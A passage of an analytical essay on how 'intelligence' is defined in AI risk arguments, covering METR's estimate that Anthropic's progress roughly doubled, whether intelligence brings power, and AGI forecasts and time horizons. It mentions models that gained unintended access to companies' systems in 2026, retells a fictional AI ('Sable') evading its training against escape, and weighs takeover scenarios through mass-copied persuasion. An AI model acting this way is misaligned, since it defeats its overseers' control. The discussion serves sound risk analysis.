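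Here *k* is a constant. *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they get in one another's way. *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if *λ* is greater than *β*, and slower if it is smaller. Suppose *λ* is 0.6, so that doubling the number of researchers speeds up the work by about 50%. Then there is an explosion if *β* is 0.4, but not if it is 0.8. Thorstad's evidence shows that *β* is above zero, but the argument depends on whether it is above *λ*. He is right that defenders of the argument have to supply evidence on this covering many generations.

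Ord points out that this models an explosion in efficiency or labour, not in intelligence. The model defines *G* clearly but leaves *H* open.

### AI research at Anthropic

Researchers can now measure something close to *G*, which is how much AI contributes to AI research. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

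The team concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures:

| | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
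| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR's very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors make faster progress. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders therefore have METR's judgement on the point that matters most to the first premise, but can't check the reasons for it.

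Here too, the index ranks models but doesn't establish how far apart they are, so part of the acceleration might come from uneven steps in its scale. Comparing developers can partly check this, because if the steps became easier near the top, every company whose models reached those scores would seem to speed up.

Working time is a more natural unit of measure. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double the pace of progress. By her reasoning, if AI speeds up only the software side, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before, because progress also depends on the computing power used in training. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square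 of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so she suggests about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

Her result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had twice the weight of computing power, her range of four to nine would fall to about three to five. Still, "ten days' work in a day" means the same thing to everyone, unlike ten extra points on an index.

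METR measured pace, but the first premise concerns *G′*, the best system that someone could build, however long it took. Working faster doesn't necessarily raise that limit. The evidence does bear on the premise if we redefine *G′* as the best system that a company could build within a year. Anthropic appears to be building in a year, with AI's help, systems that would previously have taken about two, which is good evidence that the process has started. To show that it is self-amplifying in Chalmers's sense, researchers would need figures for several generations, with proportional gains that did not shrink.

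### Which abilities rise with it?

METR has evidence for an *H* that is performance on well-specified tasks, which have a clear right answer or a clear test of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update later in November, covers public models and adds less tidy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, less well than people did. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved software problems that no public model tested earlier had solved, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to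 focus on.

This weakness affects both premises. Good judgement is an *H* that many people care about, and it may also be part of *G*, because researchers have to choose which ideas to pursue. If machines did everything else quickly but their judgement did not improve, AI research might go only as fast as people could make those choices.

Chalmers points out that *G* need not track *H* directly, as long as it tracks the ability to create systems with *H*. A machine that was excellent at AI research but hopeless at persuasion might train another machine to persuade. But developers now improve models largely by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which is harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. With present methods, then, the abilities most likely to rise with *G* are those that are easy to check. Breaking into a computer is easy to check because the attempt either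 works or fails, but it is much harder to score whether a system knows when not to try.

So far, more *G* has not meant more of every dangerous *H*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

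### Where the difficulty goes

The conclusion follows from the premises whatever *G* and *H* stand for, so a sceptic can't fairly fault the logic for leaving the quantities and their connection unspecified. But anyone who wants to use the argument to predict something has to say what the letters stand for, and that choice determines which premise is hard to defend.

Good in effect chose a very broad *G*, all the intellectual activities of any human. That makes the second premise easy to support, since *G* already includes science and strategy, but it makes the first hard, because all these activities would have to keep improving together. Someone who chooses a narrow *G*, such as the efficiency of training software, can test the first premise by timing successive versions, but will find it harder to show that more efficient software leads to, say, better military strategy.

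With a narrow *G*, Chalmers's substitution does move most of the difficulty into the premise about correlation. This is still an improvement, because the difficulty was already there but harder to see. When "intelligence" stands in for both letters, evidence that machines are speeding up programming looks like evidence that they are getting better at everything. With separate letters, someone who cites METR's estimate to show that machines will soon outmanoeuvre governments also needs separate evidence of that ability.

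## Whether more intelligence means more power

Even if machines speed up AI research, the risk argument still requires the premise that a system much more intelligent than people would gain control over them. How much evidence this premise needs depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is skill at achieving goals in the actual world, even against resistance, the premise is true almost by definition, because control over the world helps with nearly any goal. If intelligence is *g* or efficiency in learning, the premise is a causal claim that could be false.

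### Hanson's objection

In the 2008 discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson told Yudkowsky it was not yet clear what distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. An heir who uses his inheritance to buy his first choice among a million houses has hit a one-in-a-million target, which is about 20 bits of optimization power.

Another reader answered that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, since someone who buys a phone pays for the work of the engineers who designed it. But the buyer gets what he wants even if the engineers are all cleverer than he is.

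Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits a mind scores in some arbitrary domain. The next day he added that intelligence requires efficiency, so a better general can win with fewer troops. By this standard, Hanson's heir is not a genius. But Yudkowsky also said that when two equally intelligent sides compete, the richer one usually wins. The premise about control is then no longer true by definition, because a mind that uses a little money brilliantly may lose to one that wastes a lot.

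Hanson suggested borrowing the economist's production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. This lets one ask how much output rises when intelligence rises and everything else stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that power is intelligence multiplied by resources. A newcomer with twice the intelligence of its rivals and a hundredth of their resources has a fiftieth of their power. If its resources grow by 20% a year and theirs by 5%, it needs about 30 years to catch up. If its resources double every year instead, it needs about six. How soon a more intelligent mind can match its rivals' power therefore depends heavily on how fast it can turn intelligence into resources.

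Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could specify such a function for minds in general. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he points out that knowledge has no standard unit, since two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Market prices put a value on most things, but those prices are only as sensible as the traders who set them.

### Was Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived?

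The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel arrived at Hanson's objection eighteen years later. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. He came to see that this basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

A defender of the definition can give everyone the same starting position, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Stalin inherited a party and a secret police, so a fair test would measure what he could have achieved without them. This removes the absurdity but reopens the question of whether more intelligence means more power. A machine that does best from equal starting positions may not gain control from its actual one, on computers that other people own. If intelligence includes the advantages a system already has,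 the claim that more intelligence means more power is nearly true by definition, but if it excludes them, the claim needs evidence.

### What test scores predict in people

If intelligence means what mental tests measure, there is plenty of evidence about people. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) collects correlations from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. Its figures for education, occupation and income come from Strenze's own 2007 meta-analysis.

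| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 59 |
| Job performance, rated by supervisors | 0.53 | 425 |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 45 |
| Promotions at work | 0.28 | 9 |
| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

Intelligence has a correlation of 0.20 with income, the same as parents' income does, and so accounts for 4% of the variance. Someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above the average, can expect an income about 0.4 standard deviations above average. If incomes followed a bell curve, that would put her ahead of about 66% of people.

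The links with power over others are fairly weak too. Intelligent people are somewhat more likely to become leaders. Among leaders, intelligence correlates at 0.33 with how much the group produces, but at only 0.17 with how the other members rate them. The correlation between intelligence and negotiation is close to zero, which counts somewhat against scenarios in which a machine persuades its guards to let it out, although the data cover only 862 people.

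There is also more than one explanation for the correlations. Strenze describes three:

- Intelligent people are better at solving the problems that life presents.
- Children from prosperous homes do better both in tests and in careers, because of the same advantages.
- Colleges and employers select people by test scores, so the score itself opens doors.

He concludes that the first two operate, since intelligence still predicts success after researchers control for parents' education, occupation and income. Direct research on the third is very scarce. Only the first would clearly carry over to a machine, which has no parents and doesn't go to college. Researchers regard education as a key link between people's abilities in youth and their later success, according to *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* (2025), and a machine would need some other link.

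### An IQ of 300, and a chimpanzee

If the line for income continued beyond the human range, a machine with an IQ of 300 would be 13.3 standard deviations above the average in IQ and would have an expected income about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. About one person in 260 earns at least that much, so an income at that level would not give the machine control of the world.

Extending the line downwards shows why we shouldn't trust this result. Psychologists have no way to place a chimpanzee on the IQ scale, but suppose we put one eight standard deviations below the average person. The line predicts that it would out-earn about 5% of people. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* when he asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund. He says that all the data on the market value of IQ concern differences within one species. Bostrom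 suggests in *Superintelligence* that the gap between a person and a superintelligent machine might be more like the gap between a beetle and a person than the gap between an average person and a scientific genius.

The example of chimpanzees shows that the line relating intelligence to power bends somewhere below the human range, but not that it bends upwards above that range. A sceptic could say that taking part in an economy requires a minimum of intelligence, and that beyond this minimum, luck and connections matter more and more. The human data fit that account about as well as they fit Bostrom's.

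### Physicists don't run the world

Patel observes that the most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning, and suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with that ability than with height. The observation is true, but it is weaker evidence against a link between intelligence and power than it looks. Suppose power and intelligence correlated at 0.5, much more than income and intelligence do. Someone in the top 1 in 30,000 for power would be four standard deviations above average in power but, on average, only two above in intelligence, an IQ of 130. In a country of 300 million, about seven million people would score higher than that. So even if intelligence were one of the main causes of power, the most powerful people would usually not be the most intelligent. One of Patel's readers asks whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president, and says that charisma,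 risk tolerance and a desire for power also matter.

More importantly, Patel argues that power depends on more than strategic reasoning. A president, for example, is powerful because the government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people accept that government as legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because their designers left out nearly everything except strategic reasoning. Developers are now making AI systems more intelligent mainly by training them on valuable tasks such as programming, and he doubts that skill at those tasks brings much power.

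Patel thinks intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who reports that national IQ correlates strongly with national outcomes, while individual IQ correlates only modestly with income. The national figures are contested, and part of that correlation probably exists because wealth pays for the schools and nutrition that raise test scores. Patel expects that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and that no single AI will outthink the world.

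If people depended on machine-run firms for food and electricity, they could lose control without any machine plotting against them.

### A tool, or a rival with tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans have always gained it through technology. Modern people have much the same brains as ancient people, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate, so they are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool that adds to human power.

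Narayanan and Kapoor also expect chess, where machines far outperform people, to be unusual. In many important tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, unlike most claims about superintelligence. For safety, they recommend methods engineers already use elsewhere, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs and building in ways to shut it down.

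Their historical argument works only if AI remains a tool. A steam engine adds to its owner's power because it has no plans. If a machine pursues a goal its owner does not share, its abilities work against the owner, and the dispute is about whether people will build such machines. The advice about permissions is sound in either case. Yudkowsky himself remarks that Kasparov could have beaten Deep Blue by kicking the computer off the table, if the rules had let him use any means. Deep Blue's chess skill would have been useless against an opponent who controlled the room. But permissions protect people only from a system that cannot get round them. The models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 used their skill to gain access that nobody had meant them to have, though they did not take control of anything important.

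### Ten thousand ordinary swindlers

Machines could also gain power in ways that correlations among humans don't reflect. A person has one body and needs decades to train a successor, whereas anyone with enough hardware can copy a program in minutes. A swindler of average ability who telephones 50 people a day and deceives one in a thousand finds a victim every 20 days. Ten thousand copies of a program with the same skill would find 500 a day. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no machine will be much more persuasive than a trained person, the copies together would have more influence than any individual swindler has had.

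Speed multiplies power in the same way, as in Hutter's simulated society that does years of work in a day. Patel thinks power comes from getting many people to work together, so coordination may matter more. One reader replies that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself, share weights and transfer memories, and that machines will communicate more easily with one another than with people. A commenter on a repost of Patel's essay adds that human groups have to combine people with different talents, since a great physicist may be hopeless at politics and a successful politician may have no idea what physics makes possible. One system could in principle understand both, and thousands of instances could act on that understanding together.

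These replies address communication better than loyalty. Copies of a program whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips would all share that goal, but copies that each aimed to finish their own task could compete for the same processors. Identical copies would also have the same weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one would probably work on all of them. The copies would need hardware too, which people own for now.

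The usual evidence that intelligence brings control is humans' dominance over other species, and this too is evidence about groups. A reader commenting on *Optimization* said he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island could build nothing better than a litter or a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and gave this as one reason for speaking of optimization processes instead of individual optimizers.

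So humans came to dominate chimpanzees by accumulating knowledge and cooperating in large numbers over many thousands of years, not because each person could outwit each chimpanzee. Chimpanzees had as much time and did not do it, which suggests that some difference in mental ability was necessary. The record therefore supports a narrower premise, that beings much better at accumulating knowledge and working together will eventually dominate those who are worse at it. A language model starts with much of what people have written down, so it might need far less time to accumulate knowledge. On the other hand, people can inspect language models, train them and decide which ones to keep, which chimpanzees could not do with early humans.

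### Naming the dangerous abilities

Several writers have proposed doing without the word "intelligence" because it makes the premise either empty or hard to test. Yudkowsky's practical reason in *Optimization* was that if a machine wiped out humanity, anyone who had insisted it was only mechanical and "not really intelligent" would die too.

Adams (2026), in *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is*, is sceptical of AI disasters and recommends using computational complexity, the mathematical study of how much work a problem requires. It has exact definitions and can be used to prove that some problems are beyond any practical machine. But these limits apply to people too. If no computer can plan a perfect military campaign, no general can either, and the side with the better imperfect plan still has the advantage. Most of complexity theory also concerns the hardest cases of a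 problem, so its limits may not apply to an attacker who can choose an easy case, as a thief can choose a badly protected bank.

The engineer Eric Drexler separates capability from agency. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes a future in which AI consists of many services, each with a limited task. One might translate, another design chips, and another develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, although none would have long-term goals of its own. This makes testing easier, because an evaluator can check each service against its task and look for behaviour that goes beyond it. But a collection of harmless services could still act as an agent if somebody connected them and gave them a goal. Customers also have reasons to prefer a system that does the whole job, and the AI agents already common in business suggest that developers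 are willing to build such systems.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* breaks the word up into six "cognitive superpowers":

- improving its own intelligence;
- strategy;
- social manipulation;
- hacking;
- technological research;
- producing wealth.

The human figures are a good reason for such a list. If intelligence hardly predicts success in negotiation even among people, a test of mathematics is a poor guide to how well a machine would manipulate anyone. Hacking and parts of research are fairly easy to test. Manipulation is harder, because a realistic test would harm its subjects. Nobody can run a trial of a strategy that takes ten years. Bostrom adds that a system with only the first superpower could use it to acquire the others. If so, an evaluator who found no sign of the other five could not rule out the danger, and the argument would again depend on how self-improvement works.

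Carlsmith's premises replace intelligence with advanced capability and add two other properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans. Strategic awareness means that this model represents fairly accurately what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people. The chess engine Stockfish searches for good moves, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model of the board doesn't represent electricity or programmers. A language model can explain how coups succeed, but to find out whether it has strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, an evaluator has to check whether it uses this information in its plans.

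Carlsmith defines advanced capability as excelling at tasks that bring power today, but this doesn't quite establish the premise, because those tasks bring power to the people and organizations that do them now. A machine that did brilliant research might enrich only its owner, which would leave the machine in a position like Trevithick's. The definition also depends on what brings power in today's world. If many companies owned machines that did excellent research, such research might give none of them an advantage over the rest.

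An online essay, *"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"*, describes intelligence by three qualities of character instead of a list of skills. A relentless system keeps trying after it fails. A resourceful one seeks out many possible resources and uses them in unusual ways. A creative one finds entirely new ways of looking at a problem. Part of the phrase comes from the investor Paul Graham, who wanted company founders to be "relentlessly resourceful". The essay's author once found a cinema too loud and began planning how to change the whole chain's policy. Then it occurred to him to ask at the front desk, and the staff turned the volume down.

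To explain the danger, the essay retells a story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company trains an AI called Sable to keep looking for new approaches and also not to escape. While working on difficult mathematics, Sable tries so many new ways of thinking that its thoughts no longer resemble the ones it was trained to avoid. The prohibition on escaping then stops working, because it covered only the thoughts the developers had anticipated, while Sable's persistence applies to every obstacle. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real systems, but it describes a mechanism that researchers could look for.

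An evaluator could test the proposal by blocking the obvious solution to a problem and counting how many different approaches a system tries before it succeeds or gives up. The essay described language models as bad at this, and suggested getting useful work from systems that know a great deal but give up easily. The 2026 break-ins suggest that some models no longer give up easily. One reader offered a dollar to anyone who thought of turning the idea into a benchmark but chose not to, presumably because developers would train models to score well on such a benchmark.

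Other readers thought the phrase left out discernment, the ability to tell which attempts are worth continuing. They noted that a simple program can make a model keep trying forever, and that models often get stuck in loops of increasingly hopeless attempts. Another reader wrote that people at Palisade, an AI safety organization, cut such discussions short by saying they worry about "superhuman strategic capabilities". Those capabilities include discernment, but they are harder to test than persistence.

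All these replacements describe what one system can do, but none of the ten thousand swindlers had any unusual ability. To judge how much power a system could gain, an evaluator would also need to know how many copies could run at once, how fast they would work, and which bank accounts, machines and people they could reach.

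## Which concepts serve forecasts and safety thresholds

Forecasters ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and companies and governments write rules about what should happen when it does. Forecasts and rules both need a description of that level that different people will interpret the same way. Such a description is hard to write, because small changes in wording have moved forecasts by decades.

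### Every task, or every occupation

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any advantage of simply being human, as in jury service, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt.

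Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet in all three surveys, respondents gave these two milestones a 50% chance of arriving by dates that were far apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey's date for full automation, which was 122 years away.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap |
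|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and full automation questions got different answers. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full automation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may bring obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite being instructed not to. None of these explanations depends on differences in what respondents knew about AI.

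The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents received a list of years and gave the probability of HLMI by each, while others received a list of probabilities and gave the years. HLMI was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 in the second's. This difference is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

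The term "human-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) also has more than one definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that defined it as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet that standard and still be worse than people at almost a tenth of those tasks, so dates forecast for it are not comparable with dates for HLMI defined as outperforming people at every task.

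Different people can also give very different forecasts under the same definition. Epoch AI describes a group of forecasters, mostly with some experience in AI, who had made predictions about progress in 2025. Given AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, half of them expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The difference from the 2047 forecast must therefore come from the two groups' beliefs or from events between the surveys.

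People can check the answers to narrower questions. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, but by July 2026 it had solved one, the cycle double cover conjecture. When asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, they most often named computer and mathematical jobs. Nobody can yet score the forecasts they made for "every task".

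### 2027 or 2050

People often call forecasts of this kind "AI timelines", but *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that the phrase may refer to. They include the development of a system with particular abilities, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death.

Two forecasts from 2026 seem to differ by more than twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues) gives the views of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

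| | Forecasting Research Institute | Lifland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | April–May 2026 | November 2026 |
| Milestone | AGI | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| Standard | Outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
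| What has to happen | Most of the panel agrees that a commercially available system meets the standard | Such an AI arrives |
| Assumption | It happens before 2100 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecast | Median of 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The year 2050 is not quite what it seems. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and gave dates on the assumption that it would. On that assumption there was a 25% chance by 2039, so the overall chance by then was about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, probably in the late 2050s. (This combines medians from different questions, so it is rough.)

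Differences in wording can't explain most of the disagreement. Outperforming top experts is harder than outperforming a 90th-percentile professional, so if both groups had the same beliefs, the AI Futures Project's milestone should come later, yet it comes much earlier. The institute's requirements about cost, commercial sale and agreement could each add some delay, but someone who expected machines to outperform top experts in 2027 would hardly expect most of a panel to deny it for another twenty years.

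Timing explains part of the remaining disagreement. The panel answered six months before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which Lifland and colleagues call the biggest single influence on their new forecast. The panel also seems to have underestimated progress. It predicted that by the end of 2026 some model would be able to do, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

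Faster progress in software doesn't show that machines will soon be better than experts at everything. The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and considers it likely in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that METR's evidence bears on this milestone but denies that it bears on the step from there to expertise in all fields. Tadepalli is right that METR did not study that step. People who expect slow progress usually think it will require data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. They could agree with people who expect fast progress about everything happening inside Anthropic and still disagree about this step.

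People who share a definition and work together can still disagree about when it will be met. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's forecast for an "Automated Coder". Their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. The dates by which they were 90% confident it would exist ranged from 2030 to 2070.

### Is it AGI?

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. As Aguilera Briones describes it, they separated how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. Performance has five levels: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. They classed the leading language models as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level, but thought most earlier uses of "AGI" matched "Competent AGI", which no public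 system had reached.

Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Morris's group left out physical tasks without explaining why, though these are no harder to test than mental ones. Morris's group also wanted tests to cover things people value beyond money, even when those are hard to quantify. Both choices can change the level a system is assigned.

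Aguilera Briones compared what different definitions implied about the systems of 2024 and 2025:

- If AGI means outperforming people on a chosen set of tasks, the systems qualified, provided one accepted the tasks.
- If it means doing most economically valuable work, nobody could tell without evidence that machines were replacing workers.
- On DeepMind's scale, they were below the competent level.
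- On the checklist of human abilities that Hendrycks and his co-authors use, they fell short.
- If AGI means learning new skills efficiently, they failed.

Later scores on ARC-AGI-2 have undermined the last verdict. The other verdicts rest on different evidence, so they need not change. As AI systems improve, they may therefore meet each definition in a different year.

Aguilera Briones also noticed that an argument can rely on two definitions at once. For example, someone shows that a model outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks, then announces that it has reached that adult's level. The conclusion suggests that the model has the adult's whole range of abilities, although the evidence covers selected tasks. For this reason, Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the answer, who certifies it and who may revise the standard. These are sensible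 questions when contracts or regulations depend on whether a company has built AGI.

Majumdar argues that no one-sentence definition is adequate. "Human-level" doesn't specify which humans, and no system could be "able to solve any problem", since mathematicians have proved that some problems have no general method of solution. He also proves that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Evaluators need much less than that. By testing a system on 1,000 tasks chosen at random from a fixed set, they can usually estimate its success rate to within about three percentage points, though the estimate applies only to tasks of that kind.

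More test results may not end the argument, because realists and pluralists about intelligence draw opposite conclusions from the same models, as Oldenburg and colleagues observe. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues saw GPT-4 as an early form of general intelligence because it did well in many fields, and they thought further work could supply what was missing. Mitchell doubts that such successes are steps towards general intelligence at all, and quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared claims of this kind to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

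Realists and pluralists also disagree about regulation. Realists tend to favour rules, such as licensing, based on a system's general capability. Pluralists prefer rules for each application, so that medical software and driverless cars face different tests. But they can still agree on whether a model broke into a particular computer, even if they disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

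### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon describes ability without using the word "intelligence". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The evidence comes from more than a hundred software tasks. A simple curve of the kind METR fits is

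$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, so a headline that omits the success rate could be wrong by a factor of four.

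METR (2026) explained in January that the time horizon measures how much human work a model can replace. People often mistake it for how long the model can work without help, but METR notes that models usually finish much faster than people.

Hours are easy to understand, but the measurements are imprecise. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR can set an upper limit on a model's horizon only if some tasks are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the set. The estimate also depends more on the statistical method when few tasks remain unsolved. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake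 had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time. However, the trend could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks.

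AI time horizons can grow at a steady rate even if ability does not. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

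Time horizons have still been useful to forecasters, because forecasters can find out within months that their predictions were wrong. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she already thought this was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

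Time horizon has two weaknesses as a warning of danger. First, horizons may rise faster than judgement, because developers train models mainly on tasks that are easy to check. Second, a dangerous task may be short. A person needs only a few minutes to write a deceptive message, and a machine with a horizon of ten minutes could send a million of them.

### What a company would give up

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by which of two options an AI company would choose. An Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely entirely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. These definitions are about whether AI research still needs people, which matters for safety, and they don't use a scale of intelligence.

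No company is likely to make such a choice just to help forecasters, so they need indirect evidence. The project first used time horizons, but Lifland and colleagues found it unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to use the *uplift*, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. In their simple model, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the uplift is now *u*, the doubling time is *d*, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait is

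$$d \times \log_2 \frac{20 - 1}{u - 1}$$

Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. With those values, the Automated Coder would arrive after about 21 months, in May 2028.

But the estimate of present uplift depends on how the question is worded. Anthropic's figure of about 12 times came from informal polls that asked staff how much the latest model sped up their own work. OpenAI instead asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep using the newest models rather than an older one, GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3 times. He adds that people who say they are 12 times as productive might hesitate to say they are 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing.

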